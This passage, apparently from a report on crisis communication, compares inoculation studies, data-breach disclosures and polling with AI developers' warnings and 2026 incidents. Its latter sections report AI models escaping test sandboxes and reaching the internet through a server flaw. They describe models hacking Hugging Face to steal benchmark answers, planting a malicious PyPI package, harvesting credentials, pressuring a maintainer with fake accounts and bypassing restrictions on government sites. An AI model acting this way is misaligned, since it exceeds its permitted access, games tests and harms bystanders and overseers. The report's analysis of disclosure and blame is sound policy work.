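|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude after the accusation | −0.96 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| Belief in the accusation | 4.83 | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| Likelihood of passing it on | 5.29 | 5.18 | 4.05 |

Only the message that acknowledged the criticism did significantly better than silence. People who had seen it also thought of more arguments against the accusation, which partly explained why their attitudes held up. Among people who identified with the company, attitudes barely changed, and none of the messages made a significant difference. The ten-day gap is an important strength, since most other experiments last a few minutes. But each group had only 20 to 24 people who felt distant from the company,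 and the differences might shrink in a larger study.

A bigger limitation is that the retailer could answer the accusation with a court ruling that it had kept enough stock. A company whose product kills people after it warned that this might happen has no comparable defense. It can explain its precautions and why it thought the benefits justified the risk, but the accident will have weakened that argument.

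Wigley's *Relative effectiveness of bolstering and inoculation approaches in crisis communication* tested messages using a company's real crisis. Inoculation protected the company's reputation, but no better than messages that simply praised the company or described its good works. Unlike Wan and Pfau, Wigley found no harm from inoculation when the crisis did not happen. People who had read the inoculation message rated the company more highly than a control group did.

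*Using Inoculation Messages as a Pre-Crisis Strategy* (Communication Currents, 2016) describes the most relevant experiment. Bobi Ivanov and colleagues gave half of 355 Americans a message from the secretary of Homeland Security. The secretary said that terrorist attacks might occur and that people might lose confidence in the department, then described the attacks the department had prevented and its ability to respond. Everyone later saw a simulated news report that an airliner had exploded over Nevada, killing 253 passengers.

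People who had read the message were afterwards more confident in the department's ability to prevent attacks and handle a crisis. They were also less afraid of flying in general, but no less afraid immediately after the news. The message seems to have protected trust better than it reduced the initial alarm. A later study by the same group, *The potential for inoculation messages and postinoculation talk*, found that people who talked more about attacks and the government's ability to handle them were less likely to postpone flights. Conversation seemed to make people more fearful in Jagiello and Hills's chains of messages about nuclear energy, but it evidently doesn't always have that effect.

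This does not prove that warnings protect the people responsible for a disaster. Terrorists had blown up the airliner, so the department was at worst guilty of failing to stop them. Much of its message was also reassurance, and the experiment did not compare it with a bare statement that attacks might succeed.

### Data breach laws

Data breaches are useful for studying the same effects in real life because they are common, share prices react within hours, and the law often requires companies to disclose them. California's notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every American state had one. Since 2018 the European Union has generally required organisations to tell their regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

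A breach notice is partly a warning, because people whose data has been stolen can still change their passwords or stop criminals from opening accounts in their names. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American notification laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. That benefit is modest, but it helps the people who were notified, not just the company's reputation.

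The laws probably also reduce the credit a company gets for coming forward. Customers who know the company had to write to them have little reason to see the letter as a sign of honesty. A company could still gain by telling people sooner or in more detail than the law requires, but its own lawyers may object. *How to tell the crisis* notes that crisis teams want quick and full disclosure, while legal advisers worry about the consequences of what a spokesperson says.

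A 2018 study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared how share prices responded to breaches that American companies had disclosed and to breaches that outsiders had discovered. Prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of disclosure if the company had come forward, and by about 3.6% in the month of discovery if it had not. If the two groups of breaches were equally severe, a company would do better to come forward whenever the chance of exposure was more than about one in five. But the researchers also found signs that companies hide their worst breaches, so part of the difference reflects how severe the breaches were.

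### Equifax and Uber

Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, was the first to report its own breach and still suffered an enormous backlash. In March 2017 the Department of Homeland Security warned companies about a flaw in a widely used piece of web software. Equifax told its staff to install the fix, but nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Hackers got in through that site in May. Equifax noticed them on 29 July and told the public on 7 September that they had taken data on 143 million Americans, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. It later raised the figure to about 147 million.

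Equifax's share price fell by about a third in little more than a week, and its chief executive left before the end of the month. In 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities.

Equifax waited almost six weeks to disclose its breach, which made it look secretive even though nobody had forced it to speak. The company said it had needed the time to work out whose data the hackers had taken. Three executives had sold shares worth $1.8 million days after the breach was discovered. An internal inquiry concluded that they had not known about it, but the sales still looked bad. Equifax's website for victims worked badly, and the company's staff repeatedly directed people on Twitter to an imitation site.

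A faster announcement would have prevented some of this anger, but probably not most of it. Equifax had received a specific warning about the flaw and failed to act on it, which made the breach easy to foresee and prevent. Most of the victims also had no real choice about sharing their data, which banks and shops had sent to Equifax, so the company could not suggest that they had accepted the risk.

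In late 2016 two hackers obtained data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, mainly names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with the licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. Uber hid the breach by paying the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws and having them sign agreements to keep quiet. A new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, revealed this in November 2017 and dismissed the security chief, Joe Sullivan.

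In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with every American state, or about $2.60 for each person affected worldwide. Equifax paid about $3.90 per victim, but the Uber data was far less sensitive. The comparison is rough because the settlements covered different claims. The consequences of concealment are clearer in the criminal case. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber when Sullivan hid the new one from the agency. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

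Khosrowshahi could blame his predecessors when he disclosed Uber's breach, so the case is a poor test of what happens when managers disclose their own failures. Boeing's managers could not blame predecessors when they finally described MCAS to airlines after the Lion Air crash.

### Warnings to investors

Some companies that suffer breaches have warned about them in writing beforehand. Publicly traded American companies have had to list their main risks in their annual reports since 2005, and a 1995 law protects them from some lawsuits over failed forecasts if they gave meaningful cautions. Researchers can compare these warnings with what happened next.

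In a 2013 study, Tawei Wang, Karthik Kannan and Jackie Rees Ulmer used the wording of companies' disclosed security risk factors to predict which companies would later have a breach in the news. Their model was correct about 77% of the time. Companies that described how they were reducing the risk were less likely to have a breach. The stock market's reaction to a breach also varied with the type of warning the company had given.

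The study supports the idea that investors react to a breach differently depending on what they have read, but it can't show that better wording would have protected any particular company. The researchers could not assign risk factors to companies at random, and a company that describes its precautions may simply have better precautions and less serious breaches.

In a newer study from 2023, Chris Florackis, Christodoulos Louca, Roni Michaely and Michael Weber scored companies by how closely their cybersecurity risk factors resembled those of companies that hackers had attacked. Shares in companies with high scores earned up to 8.3% more a year than others, but did worse when investors were especially worried about cyberattacks. The higher returns suggest that investors had paid less for the shares because they recognised the risk. If so, a warning does some of its harm to the company before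 the breach, much as the nuclear operator's candour in the worked example lowered public acceptance.

Shareholders, however, are an unusual audience. They can sell within seconds, they read the risk factors in annual reports or pay someone who does, and they care mainly about money. A customer whose medical records have leaked is unlikely to feel better because the company's annual report mentioned the risk of hacking.

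### Risks that have already happened

Companies get into legal trouble when they keep warning in their risk factors that something "could" happen after it already has. Readers assume it has not happened yet, so the warning reassures them. This was the central issue in several American cases.

In March 2018 Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that could have exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users. An internal memo warned that disclosing it would attract regulators' attention and comparisons with Facebook's troubles. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit allowed much of the case to proceed because warning that something might happen can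 mislead people if it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, improperly obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook knew about this by the end of 2015, but its next annual reports described misuse of data as something that might happen. In 2019 it paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over these statements. Shareholders also sued, and the Ninth Circuit let their case proceed in 2023. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that a warning about the future is not a statement about the past. The court heard the case in November 2024, then dismissed it without deciding it, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place.

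The software company SolarWinds had more success defending its warnings in court. Hackers believed to be working for Russia had hidden malicious code in its updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them before the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. The SEC sued in 2023, alleging among other things that SolarWinds had given investors generic warnings while its own staff knew of serious weaknesses. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He thought the company had described the dangers clearly enough, and that two earlier incidents did not require it to rewrite the warning because its staff had not yet understood how they were connected.

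The surviving claim concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website describing its good security practices, so the reassurance had exposed the company to more legal risk than the warning had. The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025.

These outcomes depend a good deal on what each company knew and when. Alphabet had a memo about a specific bug, whereas SolarWinds had unexplained incidents. In October 2024 the SEC also fined Unisys, an IT company and SolarWinds customer, $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew hackers had broken into its systems twice. A company that warns early therefore has to keep the warning up to date, and each update is an admission that may start a scandal. Some lawyers respond by adding a phrase such as "we have experienced, and may again experience, attacks" to every report, which may satisfy a court but gives readers almost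 no information.

### Forgiveness or resignation

People receive so many breach notices that they may have stopped paying attention to them. In 2021, Peter Mayer and colleagues used a public database to show 413 people which breaches, if any, had exposed their data. Of these people, 73% had been affected by at least one breach, but they had not known about 74% of the breaches the researchers showed them. When people have missed a notice, we can't judge from their lack of anger whether the company handled the breach well.

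Those who do notice often react mildly. Lillian Ablon and colleagues at the research organisation RAND surveyed about 2,000 American adults in 2015. About a quarter remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Of these, 77% were highly satisfied with the company's response, and only 11% stopped dealing with it. Share prices usually recover too, and even Equifax's did within about two years.

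The satisfied customers may have forgiven the company, perhaps because it told them promptly and most of them had lost no money. But other evidence suggests resignation. Joseph Turow and colleagues surveyed 1,506 Americans in 2015 about companies collecting their data, and 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. When Yixin Zou and colleagues interviewed 24 people after the Equifax breach, many knew that criminals might misuse their data but had done little to protect themselves. Some thought it would not happen to them, some were put off by the cost, and some were waiting until something went wrong.

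Some people also blame themselves. In the study by Mayer and colleagues, only 14% of participants attributed a breach to outside causes such as the hackers or the company, while many blamed habits such as reusing passwords. Years of advice about choosing better passwords may have shifted responsibility to users more effectively than any warning label, and with much less justification, because reusing a password can make a breach more damaging but rarely lets hackers into a company's database.

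Nobody seems to have tested directly whether frequent notices cause indifference, for example by sending some people every notice and others only the serious ones. Still, forgiveness and resignation should lead to different behaviour. People who have forgiven a company have no reason to want new rules for it, whereas people who feel powerless may welcome rules they can't impose themselves, and may act when somebody makes it easy. Janakiraman and colleagues found in 2018 that a retailer's customers spent less after a breach, but also moved to the retailer's sales channels that hackers had not reached.

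Americans could not easily leave Equifax, but in 2018 Congress made it free to freeze their credit records. The following year's settlement offered victims up to $125 in cash from a $31 million fund, enough to pay about 248,000 people in full. Within a week, so many had applied that the Federal Trade Commission warned them to expect far less. Millions of people evidently still remembered the breach two years later, though many people would apply for $125 without being angry.

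## AI developers' warnings and the incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model the agent used. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the breach after escaping from a test. By September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar break-ins.

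The incidents seem to be an imperfect test of how people treat a company that causes harm after warning that it might. AI developers had warned the public about their technology for years, often in alarming terms. But most of the warnings concerned something much worse than a break-in, and they intensified just as the incidents were becoming public.

### What the companies had said beforehand

Some of the warnings predate the companies. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate in October 2013 about the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement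 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears.

These were general warnings, and Hugging Face could not have secured its servers by reading them.

More specific warnings appeared in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In September 2024 OpenAI's card for its o1 model described a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden text. The target machine had failed to start, so o1 scanned the test network, found a badly configured service that controlled the machines, and used it to get the text. Anthropic has since pointed to similar passages in its own cards. In one test, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running processes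 for users' login details.

Researchers had also published measurements of how well the models could hack. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that a group of mostly academic researchers released in May 2026. In each task, a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 120.

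Anyone who had read all this would have known that the models could attack real software and sometimes cheated to finish a task, but would not have read that a hacking test might reach the internet and hit an unrelated company. Anthropic says its audits did not lead it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never run a hacking exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real.

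Anthropic had also published a reassuring assessment, which rated the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) as "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its stated risk after the incidents but said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. A newspaper reader would have heard about extinction, while the reports of price-fixing and stolen passwords appeared in long technical documents, much as faults at Three Mile Island had been reported in weekly press releases.

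### How the incidents came to light

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, got online, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers. They then broke into its production database and copied the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the agent before OpenAI's staff got in touch.

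The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases of Claude models getting into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

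CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted.

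| Incident | When it happened | When the public heard | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | By mid-July | 16 July, and on 21 July whose models they were | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A fourth break-in, by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test | July | By September | The UK AI Security Institute |

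Anthropic published its findings within a week of making them. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, so the company might have avoided discovery by saying nothing. In the experiments on self-disclosure, people give more credit for confessing to something that might otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI had less to gain from disclosure because the breach was already public, though Hugging Face did not know who was responsible.

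But the speed of Anthropic's disclosure also shows how easily it could have found the break-ins earlier. It started its review on 23 July and had identified all three cases by the next day, more than two months after the earliest one. The company acknowledged that it and Irregular, the partner that ran the tests, could have watched the logs more closely. The experiments on avoided knowledge found that people are unforgiving of ignorance that a little effort would have prevented.

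Anthropic's first account of the incidents also changed. In July the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and said the model had reasonably believed it was in a simulation. In September, after rerunning the transcripts with altered evidence, it withdrew this account. It now thought that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly, since making the surroundings look more real barely changed what it did. Anthropic had at least said in July that it would update the post if details changed, which resembles the forewarning in Gretton's experiment on changing health advice, except that here the forewarning came from the organisation whose account later changed.

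### How the earlier warnings bore on blame

The companies were testing the models themselves, so no careless user shared the blame, and the victims had not agreed to take part. Anthropic could have blamed Irregular, but it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

Foreknowledge became an issue almost at once. In August the Democratic congressman Greg Casar led a demand that Anthropic provide information. A follow-up letter published by his office complained of incomplete answers and asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that it was at risk of such an incident. It also asked whether the three break-ins were the only ones, which they were not. If Anthropic's staff had written such a warning, it would hurt the company as TEPCO's tsunami calculation hurt TEPCO, even though Anthropic's chief executive had been warning about AI in public for years.

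The warnings also didn't make the incidents seem routine to people who follow the subject professionally. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, told clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern but made the risk "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic, which wrote the system cards, said that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults could be. If it was surprised, the cards can't have done much to prepare anyone else.

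### American opinion before and after July

Americans were turning against AI before the incidents became public. When Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated its April 2025 questions in March 2026, the share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI had risen from 69% to 74%. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In June, The Washington Stand's *Americans' Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) cited a Pew Research poll in which only 16% expected AI's effect to be positive.

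Many people also distrusted the companies' motives by then. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power", and just as many said they were doing so to replace human workers. But 71% also said they were doing so to make scientific and medical advancements, so most people did not think the companies were purely selfish.

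The best-known poll after the incidents is a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Of those surveyed, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Lange paraphrases the questions, and small changes in wording can move such numbers by several points.

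The table compares earlier and later polls on similar subjects. The earlier ones include a Fox News poll of registered voters (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), an Economist/YouGov poll (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*), and the spring survey in *AI Topline* (Annenberg Public Policy Center). The later ones include an AP-NORC poll (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*) and a survey in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (Rutgers University).

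| Subject | Before the disclosures | After the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | Economist/YouGov, May 2026: 71% too fast | AP-NORC, October 2026: 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Care or speed | Fox News, December 2025: 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach, 2 in 10 rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026: 73% put safe and responsible development first, 23% staying ahead of other countries |
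| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest | Rutgers University, late 2024: about 46% | Rutgers University, August 2026: 46% |
| The government's role | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026: 65% said it had done too little to regulate AI | AP-NORC, October 2026: about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important that it keep AI under human control |

These polls don't show a surge of anger. The share calling AI development too fast was lower in October than in May, but different pollsters asked, so the drop isn't good evidence that people had relaxed. The rise from 36% to 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos series is a fairer comparison, but it could be chance, because a poll of this size can be off by about three points in either direction, and the difference between two such polls by about four.

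Perhaps the years of warnings had led people to expect AI to do dangerous things, so they learned little from a break-in. But many people may not have heard about the break-ins, or cared about a stolen set of test answers when nobody was hurt. The warnings may also have done their damage earlier, by making people suspicious of AI before anything went wrong. Polls would look much the same under any of these explanations.

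Some large shifts within each party are also not visible in the averages. In the Rutgers survey, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. President Trump's support for rapid development probably explains more of this than anything the companies disclosed, since the same incidents are very unlikely to have reassured one party and alarmed the other. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

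Few people seem to want AI stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Similarly, after Three Mile Island, many American voters who opposed new reactors voted to keep existing ones.

### What else was happening that autumn

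On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there, saying in a public post that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his shares. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

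The companies were calling for a slowdown at about the same time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, noted that the incidents had led to more discussion of "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing development of the most advanced models. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Many of the people judging the companies' conduct in July had therefore heard new warnings from the same companies.

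People also had reasons to dislike AI that were unrelated to models escaping from tests. They feared for their jobs, and data centres had become an issue in the November elections. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver from Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was self-driving trucks.

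Polls taken a month or more apart can't separate these causes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center may come closest, because its second survey questioned 1,320 people in June and July and finished two days before OpenAI's admission (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). A third survey with the same questions could measure how opinion changed afterwards, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the earlier warnings, because there is no otherwise similar country where AI companies gave no warnings.

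Events in Congress hint that the new warnings alarmed people more than the incidents did. The break-ins in July led to letters asking questions, while within days of Coxon's resignation, dozens of members were calling for urgent action, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But members might have taken Coxon less seriously if the incidents had not come first. The Republican leadership showed no sign of hurrying, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence.

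### Whether people treated the companies differently

Comparing companies would be more informative. Anthropic's leaders had warned about AI for longer and more insistently than Meta's, and both companies' models hacked somebody. If warnings soften backlash, people should have been more forgiving of Anthropic than of Meta.

The Reuters/Ipsos and CBS questions can't test this because they cover AI companies as a group. Even a poll that named each company would be hard to interpret, since Anthropic also disclosed more incidents and described them in more detail. Anthropic's warnings did not spare it from scrutiny. By October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were targets of a developing investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

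Experiments on AI failures suggest that the public may not distinguish much between companies. In 2023 Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung published 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, of mistakes in public services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalized more from one algorithm's mistake to other algorithms than from one official's mistake to other officials, apparently because they thought algorithms were very similar to one another.

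In 2024, Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Anthis found something similar for immoral behaviour. In their second experiment, with 684 people, a named AI or a named human did something harmful. People thought worse of AIs in general after the AI's misconduct, but did not think worse of humans in general after the human's. AI companies may therefore be harmed by one another's accidents, as the French cheesemakers were by the Swiss contamination.

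Blame also depends on who else was involved. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes of cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human. In the 2026 incidents, no human shared control with the models, and some of the runs lasted more than a day with nobody intervening. That left people who were angry at the machine with only the developer to blame.

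None of these three studies varied whether the developer had warned anyone, so they can't settle the main question.

### Sales pitch, distraction or sincere belief

A warning can earn trust only if people think it is honest. In experiments on stealing thunder, a confession lost its benefit once people saw it as a tactic, and many commentators see the AI companies' warnings as a tactic too.

The media scholar Michael Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He does not say the danger is invented, but he thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. He has also studied more than seventy television commercials for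 AI, some of which suggest using it to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Like Tesla, the industry has been giving the same audience both warnings and reassurance.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from dangers that already exist, such as military AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), which reports her comments, also notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in looking like the cautious ones. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the companies may want a slowdown because they are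 spending money so fast.

Suspicion extended to the incidents themselves. Days after Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three organisations, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked in its headline whether this was "real worry or marketing". Few companies in other industries would face that question after a similar admission, because their failures don't make their products look more impressive. Brake failure, for example, makes a car look worse. When an AI company reports a hack by its model, it also shows how capable the model is, so the admission is harder to accept as a statement against the company's own interest.

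Alexander thinks all the stories about corporate plots are clearly false. He points out that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, risking about $2 million in shares. LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried, though he would gain as much from hype as anyone.

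Alexander's other main argument is that the leaders who give these warnings were giving them before they had anything to sell. Amodei had no job in technology in 2013. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was already talking about the danger of companies racing each other and neglecting safety. Alexander adds that the warnings would be incredibly dumb as plots to make money, and the hostility they have met in Washington gives him some support.

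This is good evidence that the beliefs are sincere, but it doesn't fully answer Serazio, who allows that speakers can be sincere and their words can still sell the product. It also doesn't explain why companies choose to say certain things shortly before selling shares. Old statements by one chief executive are weaker evidence about the motives of the large organisations that now write the press releases.

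Sincerity also counts against the developers. If Alexander's evidence is right, some of them have believed for more than a decade that the technology might kill everyone, and built it anyway. That clears them of cynicism, but they cannot deny that they knew of the risk. Coxon accused his former employer of "gambling with our lives", not of exaggerating the danger.

### Complaints in Washington

By October politicians were complaining about both the warnings and the disclosures. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reports that even officials who favour AI wished its leaders would stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. Lawmakers said the companies alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. The Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary". The Democratic congressman Ro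 Khanna objected to chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman saying the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits.

Khanna's complaint resembles the jurors' reaction to General Motors. Altman's remark, as Khanna described it, was candid about a trade-off, and the trade-off itself offended him. Anthropic drew a similar reaction when it proposed an AI safety bill that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 or more deaths. Laws in California and elsewhere already define AI catastrophes partly by the number of deaths, but a company that names a figure can easily sound as if it has decided how many deaths are tolerable.

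Anthropic was criticised for being too slow to disclose that Claude models had interfered with government websites. Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning the interference. The company told officials on Thursday 8 October and published its report the following evening. One official told Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". Some regulators wondered whether AI companies were deliberately releasing bad news on Friday nights or were just inexperienced.

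Most of what the October report described was minor compared with the break-ins. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the models submitted forms they should not have, bypassed restrictions on certain public data and exploited basic software flaws. One sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing somebody who matched the description. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved because some had asked it not to.

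On 25 October, nine days before the midterm elections, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that one of the models had obtained voter information. Withholding names protected the affected agencies but left reporters something to find. A company that discloses an incident in stages risks losing credit for coming forward, because each new detail can look like something it had tried to hide.

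Anthropic said it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. It had a reasonable case for waiting, since its hurried July account had turned out to be wrong. AI companies also told Curi that the administration's process for reporting incidents was unclear, and Anthropic was still working with a federal task force to develop one.

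## What the evidence implies for AI incident response

A developer whose model has harmed somebody must decide quickly whom to tell and how much to admit. The developer's statements before release limit what it can truthfully say now. No experiment has followed people from a warning about AI to a real injury, so the advice must come mostly from studies of consumer products, vaccines, cars and data leaks.

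Much of that evidence concerns people who chose to use something, but AI often harms people who never chose to use it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. In 39% of them, AI harmed members of the public during activities they could not avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. It harmed users in 35%, and some incidents harmed both groups. The true proportions may be quite different, because the database reflects what English-language journalists thought newsworthy and what a few prolific volunteers submitted.

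### What to disclose before release

The product labels that shifted so much responsibility to users named a hazard and told people how to avoid it. An AI developer can do something similar by describing specific failures, but often it is other organisations that can act on the description. For example, if a developer reports that its model looks for stray passwords when it gets stuck, its customers can remove old passwords from their files.

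Such a disclosure will probably shift less blame than a warning label on a trampoline, because the injured person may never have dealt with the developer or the customer. Its main benefit may be preventing some incidents.

It also helps to say how likely the failure is. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran ten studies of warnings about unlikely disasters. In one study, the disaster never happened, and people trusted the person who had warned of it more and blamed them less if the warning had included how likely it was. Developers often can't estimate the chance of a new kind of failure in the real world, but they can publish how often it occurred in their tests.

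California already requires some disclosure before release. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with an extremely large amount of computing power. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company can therefore comply without mentioning the smaller failures that people are much more likely to encounter.

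The same developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but they send summaries of these assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, before or apart from any customer's use of the models, so the public would probably not have seen a warning about them even if a company had written one for the state.

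There is also a dispute over whether companies are meeting the public part of the requirement. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, but did not do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Which precaution to attach to each risk

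A company that lists a danger should also say what it has done about it. In Viscusi's jury experiments, a carmaker faced smaller awards if it explained how its risk analyses had led to other safety improvements. Such an explanation probably matters even more when AI harms bystanders and there is no careless user to share the blame.

But publishing a precaution also commits a company to it. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published safety framework. The fine is trivial for a company of this size, although being found in violation could be embarrassing. The rule may also encourage companies to write vaguely, since nobody can easily prove that a company broke a promise to monitor its tests "appropriately".

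California may take some of this choice away from developers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The recommendations are not yet law, but if enacted, they would make it harder for a company to satisfy its own framework by making it undemanding.

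When no good precaution exists, a developer can say so and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. The explanation has to be one it would be willing to repeat to someone the model has injured. If it has no such explanation, it has reason to reconsider the release.

### Whom to notify, and how soon

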